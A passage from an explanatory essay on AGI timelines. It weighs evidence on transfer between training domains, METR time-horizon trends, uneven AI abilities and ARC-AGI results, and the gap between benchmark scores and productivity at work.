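Suppose a model is equally likely to use algebra or try out cases, and training on one problem raises its chance of using algebra from 50% to 90%. The odds of using algebra rise from 1 to 9. On a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, they rise from 1 to the square root of 9, or 3, so the model uses algebra 75% of the time. The training therefore raises the chance of choosing a working strategy from 50% to 75% if only algebra works on the new problem, but lowers it to 25% if only trying out cases works.

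The theory fits what the team saw when it sorted the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the question. Some of those strategies may be new to the model, but 16 attempts can easily miss a strategy it already used occasionally.

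### Which subjects benefit from training on others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a smaller Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject. The table shows how many points each copy gained on each test.

| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
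| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems involve people who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on them raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, though they can hardly have taught the model algebra. Yang's team suspects that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that training on any of the four subjects helped it use that knowledge.

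Science scores started at around 10%, and mathematics training raised them only to 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options. A model that does worse than guessing is probably often failing to give its answer in a usable format, so the gain may have little to do with science. On logic and puzzles, only training on the same subject helped much.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division among six subjects, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, though scores on the harder mathematics and programming tests rose less. Improving at logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables mostly required training on those subjects. The paper also cites research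 in which some models improved at mathematics after receiving random rewards, which can't have taught them any mathematics.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four fields by guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of ordinary scores. When models were trained on one field and tested on another, nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. Training on any of the other three fields improved general reasoning, but guaranteed accuracy on database queries stayed below 13% regardless of which other field the model was trained on.

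These results suggest that much of the transfer comes from bringing out knowledge the model already had. This supports the forecasters' case, because internet text covers a wide range of subjects, but it gives little reason to expect improvement in skills that people rarely write down.

### Professional knowledge and unfamiliar environments

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer to law, finance and medicine, which matter more for forecasts of AGI than liar puzzles do. It compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere, but the results varied widely. One 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it, while the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 in both.

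Hu's team then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area: mathematics, programming or other fields of knowledge. This model had already learned to reason step by step, so it probably had less to gain from learning the answer format. Mathematics training also helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training improved scores in law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on other fields of knowledge got better at mathematics and worse at the knowledge tests. The problem in those fields therefore wasn't only a lack of transfer, since even training on related material didn't help. A different base model did somewhat better, gaining 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 outside it after mathematics training.

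Agents act over many steps and have to cope with unfamiliar surroundings as well as unfamiliar questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models separately in each of five simulated environments, including a web shop, a household and a crafting game. Averaged over the ten trained copies, performance rose by 46 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. The larger model's success rate in the web shop fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in a grid world, where an agent moves around a simple map.

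Skills carried over much better within an environment. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training in several environments together also gave consistently strong results. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that skills carry over better when agents train in environments that contain more information and require more complex planning.

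These models are far smaller than those of leading companies, which also train on far more tasks. Within the tested range, greater size doesn't clearly solve the problem. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in the field they were trained in than outside it. Neither result rules out stronger transfer in models many times larger.

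### Time horizons in other fields

Outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial models one subject at a time, but they can check whether these models improve at a similar pace in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance software.

For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels and could fit the curve it uses for software. For others it had only an overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in software and found the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 5 minutes and half take 20. With a slope (β) of 0.6, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 10 minutes, and one that scores 70% has a horizon of about 29 minutes, which is longer than any task in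 the benchmark. Many of METR's estimates are extrapolations of this kind.

The human times were rough as well. For one mathematics benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For programming contests, he used his typical times from practising for job interviews, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. For driving, METR used reports of how far Teslas went before the driver had to take over. If a car fails at a constant rate, averaging once an hour, it has an even chance of lasting about 42 minutes.

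In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. When models had to click through programs and websites, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR left out questions about videos because a video's length hardly affected whether models answered correctly. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields.

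METR warns that these benchmarks are a poor sample of the economy. They mostly cover things AI is relatively good at and largely leave out the skills needed in management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. People may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve.

METR's later findings are broadly similar. The doubling time on its revised software tasks is within the range it had found for other intellectual work. METR still describes the trends in other fields as similar in shape but very different in level.

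### Why growth rates matter more than levels

Forecasters treat a short horizon in some field as a delay whose length depends on the growth rate. If models' horizons are 50 times shorter for operating computers than for software, computer use is 5.6 doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, it would reach the current software horizon in just under two years, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. At Tesla's rate, it would take more than nine years. A large gap in horizons can therefore matter less than a modest difference in growth rates.

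By the same reasoning, forecasters can accept that AI is very uneven and still expect it to become general soon. METR suggested that even where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes in 2025, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. A two-minute horizon would have to double about ten times to reach a working week, which would take just under three and a half years if it doubled every four months and about 17 years if it doubled every 20 months.

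But the argument assumes that the growth rates will stay similar, and METR's data can't show why they were similar. The tasks may share an underlying ability, or companies may have spent heavily on every field with a popular benchmark. If spending is the cause, AI might not improve at all in a field that nobody pays for. Driving is the only clear exception in METR's data, and the driving data come from a single company's product, which METR thinks is probably far behind Waymo's.

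### Buying breadth one field at a time

The rival explanation starts with the training environments that AI companies buy. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website, with tasks and a way to score them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, counts more than 35 young companies selling them. A copy of a food-delivery site often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, according to Barber and Denain in an Epoch AI newsletter.

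Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that such spending is reasonable. If a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task. Five runs cost $2,400, so a company that skimps on the task wastes expensive computing power. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. If a company also spent $2,400 on creating each task, an environment budget of $1 billion would pay for about 417,000 tasks.

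If practice in one web shop made a model good at every website, companies would have little reason to buy hundreds of website copies. In the experiments with agents, too, most of the improvement stayed in the environment where training took place. SemiAnalysis points out in another article that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, the gains were largest in fields where a program can check the answer. This evidence supports the view that we live in Burnham's contingent world and that the broad trend is a collection of narrow ones.

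The purchases are weaker evidence of poor transfer than they seem, because a company might also buy many environments to produce general skills. Barber and Denain cite Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks develop reasoning-like strategies on their own. Even if transfer is good, companies have a commercial reason to train models for important websites, just as employers train computer-literate staff in the company's software because mistakes there are expensive.

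### How far training on everything could go

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, asked how far AI can get if companies put "an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution if it resembles the tasks in a model's training. Burnham of Epoch AI calls Newman's question one of the "trillion dollar questions". It matters because a model trained on nearly every kind of task might not need to handle unfamiliar ones.

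In experiments by Xi and colleagues, training a model in one environment improved its performance in others by about a fourteenth as much as in the environment itself. If such gains added up, training in fourteen other environments would help with an untrained task as much as practising it directly. A company with thousands of environments would then get a great deal of general ability, even though training in each one helps only a little with the others.

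In the table from Yang and colleagues, the four mathematics gains add up to 89 points, but the model started at about 40% and could improve by at most about 60, so the gains must overlap. If training in every environment builds the same few general habits, such as checking one's work, the hundredth environment adds little to the first ten. No published experiment is large enough to show how quickly the benefit runs out in a leading model.

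No company could prepare some tasks in advance, such as learning how a particular office works. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman gives this as an example of sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People, for example, learn to drive in a few dozen hours. He doubts the common claim that language models learn as quickly as people do from examples in their instructions. If he is right, a model that had practised a hundred thousand office tasks could still take longer than a new employee to learn the customs of one firm.

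Short-timeline forecasters have two replies to the claim that models must be trained on each kind of task to do it well. The first is that researchers have measured some transfer between tasks. Mathematics training improved Qwen's programming in two separate experiments, and training agents in one environment usually helped them a little in others. SemiAnalysis also notes that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, which it says OpenAI didn't explicitly train the model to do. The controlled results are solid evidence that some transfer occurs, but the gains outside closely related fields are too small to support a forecast of AGI on their own.

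The other reply is that it may not matter how a system became broad. A model that has separately learned law, accounting and programming can do all three jobs, and customers don't care whether the skills share a cause. This is the stronger reply for the next few years, given how much the companies are spending. But, as Burnham points out, companies can sustain such breadth only while they can keep paying for it and getting good training data, so past benchmark trends are less informative once money or good training environments run short.

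AI could ease a shortage of training environments by building more of them. Many forecasters expect AI to automate programming or AI research before most other work, and those fields are close to the ones with the best training data. Reaching that first milestone would therefore require less transfer between tasks than reaching AGI. If automated researchers then found a way to make models learn from fewer examples, training models in each remaining field would take less work.

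### Fields with little data or slow feedback

Some work, such as negotiation, management or running a clinical trial, is hard to turn into training tasks. If progress comes from an ability shared across tasks, models might start far behind at such work, but the length of tasks they can complete should grow at roughly the rate seen elsewhere. If progress comes from companies training models on each field separately, these skills should lag until someone builds a suitable training environment, and then improve quickly.

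*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training with a program that checks answers to training with a reward model, a second AI that scores responses for quality. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But training with the checking program soon stopped improving performance on open-ended tasks, which have no clear right answer, whatever requests the model practised on. The models were small, but the result suggests that the checkable tasks companies find easiest to train on are the wrong source for progress in open-ended work. Training with a reward model avoids this problem only as far as the reward model's judgement of quality can be trusted.

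Slow feedback is harder to overcome. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether an AI must train in month-long environments to do month-long jobs. AI agents work faster than people, so a month of programming might take them only days. But training does not speed up a patient's recovery or a customer's decision to renew a contract. The mathematics training by Cheng, Huang and colleagues took 200 rounds of attempts and feedback, which would take nearly 17 years at a month per round. Companies would need a realistic simulation, records of how similar cases turned out, or a model that learns from far fewer rounds.

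If transfer is strong, a model could learn most of the necessary skill in fields where feedback is fast and need only a few rounds of slow feedback. If it is weak, AI would probably improve first at the parts of doctors' and managers' jobs that someone can check the same day, such as reading a scan or drafting a budget, and much later at decisions whose results take months to appear.

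## The objection from uneven abilities

Most jobs combine tasks AI does well with tasks it does badly, and even experienced workers can find it hard to tell which is which. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as developing an idea for a new shoe, the consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, they were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without AI to get the right answer.

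GPT-4 is long out of date, and today's models might well solve that case. Critics of short timelines apply the idea of uneven abilities more generally, arguing that AI can keep getting better on average while remaining unable to do whole jobs.

### Why the weakest ability matters most

Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth 30% of the time. Its average success rate is 92.1%, but its chance of finishing the project is 0.99⁹ × 0.3, or about 27%. An AI that succeeded 92.1% of the time at every step would have the same average but finish about 44% of projects.

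Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise the chance of finishing only from 27% to 30%, while improving the weak step's success rate from 30% to 60% would raise it to 55%. Once most abilities are strong, when AI can take over a job depends largely on the weakest ability the job needs. A forecaster who extrapolates an average, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), could therefore predict automation years too early.

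A person can do the weak step, which leaves the AI with a 91% chance of completing the other nine. Or the AI can retry the step, if there is some way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Five independent attempts would include a success 83% of the time, but repeated runs in METR's data usually had the same outcome, so real retries would help less. The objection is therefore most serious for work that includes a necessary step that AI does badly and nobody can check quickly.

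### Tasks that call for judgement

Research has many steps of this kind. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

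Models are getting better at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had graded every model "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently earn the higher grade and still not be worth using. But researchers discard many of their own ideas too, so the result would be more informative if we also knew what share of their colleagues' designs METR's staff would reject. The philosophy test is better evidence of a gap because it compares models with people.

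Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him. But there are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR (2026) used only five tasks to test Opus 5.5 before its release, including a set of rated conceptual arguments and a restricted version of a popular AI research contest. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" on one task isn't enough to calculate a doubling time like METR's for software.

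### Puzzles that people find easy

Designing a good evaluation is hard for people too, but they can solve Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles without special knowledge, which makes AI's unevenness more striking. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and people can solve all of the games.

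AI has now largely caught up on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private test, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on how much a model can remember between moves.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
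| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gives the model's results at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it selects, and it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the memory features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations. It scored about 98% at both effort levels with these features. Much of its apparent weakness therefore came from losing track of its own work.

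OpenAI had found the same with an earlier model in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first level. With the two memory settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. In August, NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running the model in the company's own agent software. Both companies have an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support their explanation.

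The objection from uneven abilities is weaker when a model's failures come from the software around it, because companies can fix that software much faster than they can train a new model. The same model can then be strong in one company's set-up and weak in another's, and an employer who uses the weaker set-up still has an AI that forgets what it was doing.

### Abilities that a general factor can't reveal

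The earlier finding that one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models is compatible with a jagged frontier, where each model is much better at some tasks than at others. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who built an alternative to single-score indexes, argue that it is inconsistent to believe in both. But a general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how one model's abilities vary across tasks. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on law and 30%, 20% and 10% on reading receipts. One factor accounts for all the differences between the models, yet every model scores 60 points lower on receipts than on law.

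More importantly, the team is right that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all models have or that all of them lack, because the models don't differ in it. If every model scored zero at running a café, that ability would contribute nothing to the general factor, however many businesses needed it. The weakest-link argument is about such shared gaps.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from a list of 18 abilities instead, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. An AI model rated 16,108 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they require, from 0 to 5 or more, and people checked a sample of the ratings. The researchers then compared these ratings with each tested model's right and wrong answers. For instance, a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning if it is expected to solve about half of the questions that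 need level 4 in logical reasoning and no more than level 4 in anything else.

These profiles can predict where a model will fail. Given one question that OpenAI's o1 answered correctly and one that it got wrong, both from tasks that weren't used to fit the method, ADeLe gives the correctly answered question the higher chance of success about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ratings also show that benchmarks often test something other than what their makers say. Nine of the 14 benchmarks that the ADeLe Team examined measured none of the abilities their makers claimed to test. The nine include a law-school entrance exam and a test of medical calculations. A missing ability can therefore go unnoticed even when a benchmark is named after it.

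A later analysis of 21 models' ADeLe profiles supports the forecasters. The best models improved in all ten groups of abilities, mostly at a steady rate. In the seven groups that allowed a comparison with schoolchildren, models overtook strong 13-to-14-year-olds between mid-2023 and mid-2024. But the questions are text only, none is harder than level 5, and the analysis doesn't cover agents or any Claude models. The scoring method can also obscure a model's weaknesses. If a model fails a question because it doesn't know the chemistry, but the question's hardest requirement is mathematics, the failure lowers its mathematics score and leaves its chemistry score unchanged.

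### Comparing AI with people on four abilities

A four-axis version of the ECI, from the summer of 2026, puts people and models on the same scales. A single index can't do this well, because people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while the reverse is true of many models. The new version scores every test-taker on four abilities, each named after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

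| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody had run the newest models |

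If the trends continue, the best models will match committees of experts at agentic work by mid-2027. They will match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. The lead in science is less significant than it seems, because the science tests reward broad recall more than research ability.

The results rest on scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the researchers had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs of the analysis placed people differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group at agentic work.

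The method also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. In a simple case with two equally important abilities, *a* and *b*, and a task of average difficulty, the chance of success would be

P = σ(*a* + *b*)

If the task needs both abilities at once, as the weakest-link argument assumes, the formula is instead

P = σ(*a*) × σ(*b*)

For a model with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, the first formula gives 88% and the second gives 26%. When the researchers fitted the second kind of formula to the real data, the calculation didn't converge. A compromise between the two worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. This is some evidence that existing benchmarks let models make up for weak abilities with strong ones, but it doesn't show that the same is true of jobs.

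### Whether the weak spots keep closing

The forecasters' most common reply is that sceptics keep naming things AI can't do, and AI keeps learning to do them. Recent cases support this. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 24% to 91% in a year. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by early September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of it with its memory features on. The best model at evaluation design went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in about a year.

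The ARC-AGI cases are strong evidence that current AI has no permanent blind spot for unfamiliar puzzles. But they are a badly skewed sample of AI's weaknesses, because people compete to remove a weakness once it has a name, a score and a leaderboard. The two ARC competitions of 2026 drew 8,466 teams, which submitted 98,208 entries for nearly $1 million in prizes, while there is no such contest for noticing that a client has left something out.

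Progress in evaluation design is better evidence for the forecasters, because the task is harder to train for and METR's own staff judged the results. But it is only one task, and the results, though improved, were still not usable.

It also matters whether new weaknesses appear as fast as old ones are fixed. When AI could only answer questions, nobody worried whether it could run a shop for three months. People discover such weaknesses only when AI becomes good enough to try on harder work, so new failures can keep appearing even while AI improves rapidly. A forecast for a particular milestone depends on how many weaknesses AI must still overcome to reach it, and nobody has a list of them.

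### Whether AI research needs only a few abilities

Many forecasters answer that AI doesn't need every human ability to reach their first milestone, which is automating AI research. It could do this even if it were very bad at running a café.

Short-timeline forecasters can also point to results from inside an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. He adds that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up.

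In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, and she saw only the redacted version, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

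A twofold speed-up in research doesn't show that AI has overcome its main weakness. If a project has ten stages that each take a person a week, and AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes one week instead of ten. AI could therefore speed up research tenfold while people still made all the difficult judgements. To go beyond that, it would have to shorten the last stage too. The speed-up estimate also rests partly on the ECI, which can rise quickly even if AI stays weak at an important ability that its benchmarks don't test.

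The judgement tasks in METR's November update are a more direct test. METR chose them for their relevance to automating AI research, so the weakness they revealed is among the smaller set of abilities the forecasters care about. Some research may need little judgement, if running a thousand mediocre experiments can replace choosing one good one. That works when each experiment needs little computing power and the results are easy to recognise, but not when each one uses a large share of a company's computing power.

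### How strong AI would be when the last gap closes

Another reply is that, even if the weakest ability sets the date of AGI, AI will be far better than people at almost everything else by the time it matches them at that ability. Suppose that AI's research judgement is three years behind its programming and that the length of tasks it can do grows tenfold a year in both. When it can handle judgement tasks that take a person a week, it will be able to finish programming tasks that take a person 1,000 weeks, or about 20 years.

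Uneven abilities are a good reason to expect large effects before AGI. On the four-axis scales, models have been above every human group in scientific knowledge since 2023, several years before they are projected to reach that level in fluid intelligence. Employers can use an uneven system immediately if they reorganise work so that people do the parts it does badly.

If anything, uneven abilities make AGI later than their average would suggest, because the average passes the human level while some necessary abilities are still below it. The example assumes that the gap between programming and judgement stays at three years, but it would grow if judgement improved more slowly.

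### Having a skill and being able to learn one

Chollet's criticism applies even if AI closes every known gap. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge and practice. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practiced. If two people reach the same chess rating, one after 200 games and the other after 20,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is the better learner and would probably do better at an unfamiliar game.

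ARC Prize defines AGI similarly, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By this definition, a model that had practised every existing profession separately still wouldn't be AGI if it learned a new one slowly.

The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the view that current models can't learn efficiently. The games were unfamiliar and had no instructions, yet GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. Even if training on similar games helped, the model still had to work out the rules of each new one.

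A different ARC result supports Chollet's distinction. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%, though on a different set of puzzles. A model that small can hardly be a good general learner, so a moderately high score must be possible without general ability. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also reports what each system costs to run, because a high score matters less if it takes enormous resources.

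The ARC-AGI-3 games are also short, whereas learning a job takes months, and much of the information comes from colleagues who don't explain themselves clearly. Models still did poorly on EBR-bench, which also tests learning from experience. The ARC-AGI-3 results make it likely that AI can learn small, self-contained systems as efficiently as people, but they are little evidence of whether it could learn how a particular firm works.

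ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The foundation says openly that the series measures whatever gap remains between AI and AGI, so the target is meant to move, even if a forecaster might complain about that.

### Abilities that nobody can score

Critics also argue that benchmark makers can test only what they can check. If AI's remaining weaknesses are mostly in other kinds of work, AI systems could close every gap that benchmarks measure while their other weaknesses hardly changed.

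The charge is a little too strong, since METR's staff scored evaluation designs by reading them, and a company can ask experienced professionals to compare two reports. But expert judgement is slow and expensive, and experts may disagree, so tests that rely on it tend to be small. AI graders are cheaper, but they are least trustworthy where AI judgement is weak. In the philosophy test, for example, models scored arguments less well than people did, so they would make poor graders of arguments.

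Success on formal problems doesn't settle whether AI is generally capable either. ARC Prize's organisers concluded from the past year that leading AI can work exhaustively through open problems once they have been formalised, citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But much of a manager's or scientist's work is deciding which problem to solve.

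## The gap between test scores and results at work

A model can have every ability a job needs and still do worse at the job than on tests of those abilities. This evaluation gap is the main reason to doubt that ability on tests carries over to work.

A typical benchmark task comes with full instructions and every file it needs, and a program grades the result. At work, a colleague might only write that the weekly sales report is broken again. The programmer has to find out which report the colleague means, remember that the finance team renamed a column on Tuesday, and decide whether a quick patch will do, with no hidden tests to confirm the decision.

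### Two trials with experienced programmers

Most figures on how much AI helps programmers come from companies that sell it, as *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) points out. METR's randomised trial of 2025 was an exception. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. This should have made the tasks done with AI about as hard, on average, as the others. In a later update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

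The trial ran from February to June 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model at the start of that period, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tests, so anyone who went by the tests would have expected AI to save time. The two results are compatible because the tests measure what a model can do alone in an unfamiliar project, while the trial measured uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person, for people who knew their projects very well. If a developer needs 20 minutes for a repair, and writing the request and checking the answer takes 25, AI makes her slower even when its answer is right.

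METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (range from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so neither result is clearly different from no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

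If developers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, they can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 10% less with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 18, or by 52%. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR records a saving of only 10%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take ten times as long without AI.

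Participants also found it hard to report their hours, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing people and tasks and estimates a speedup of about 20%, using values its author deliberately chose to be on the high side. The slowdown found in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to today's AI, but it is still good evidence that a one-hour horizon on tests did not mean faster work for experts at that time.

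### Whether maintainers accept the code

SWE-bench passes any change to a program that satisfies its tests. The people who maintain the program also have to read and extend the code for years, so they may reject a change that works but duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) points to a METR study from March 2026, which found that maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. (To merge a change is to add it to the main version of the project.)

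FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Weaker models had already scored as high as 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified by the previous winter. The two benchmarks use different tasks, which must explain part of the gap, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of stricter grading alone. METR's study is better evidence of that effect because it concerns changes that had already passed.

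The problem may not last. Once a benchmark measures whether maintainers would accept the code, companies can try to raise that score, as they did with the ARC-AGI puzzles. This would close one part of the evaluation gap without showing that the rest is closing.

### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, both test AI on work that professionals are paid to do, but their first results were very different. When GDPval came out in September 2025, expert graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's on nearly half of the tasks. A month later, the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

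In GDPval, the model gets clear instructions and reference files, and usually has to produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index instead uses whole freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and small video games, many of which take a professional days. A forecaster who saw only one of the two results would have been quite wrong about how close AI was to doing paid work.

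AI has improved a lot since then. By July 2026, AI graders rarely preferred the human expert's work to the model's on GDPval. By August, the best models were about level with skilled generalists on the group of benchmarks that includes the Remote Labor Index, which suggests their score on that index had risen far above 2.5%.

Freelance work also raises a problem for this measure. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) discusses SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should be a decent guide to the hours it takes, but price didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded. METR's method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, and in SWE-Lancer they apparently weren't.

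### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Even tests of paid work use tasks that someone has selected and written up. OpenAI has more direct evidence, because its researchers give their own tasks to AI agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without anyone stepping in. The table shows the figures as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

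| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a trained model to users. AI gets some of its highest benchmark scores in programming, so the gap between scores and results at work exists even in one of its strongest fields. Inference code probably has to fit a large private system that no public benchmark resembles.

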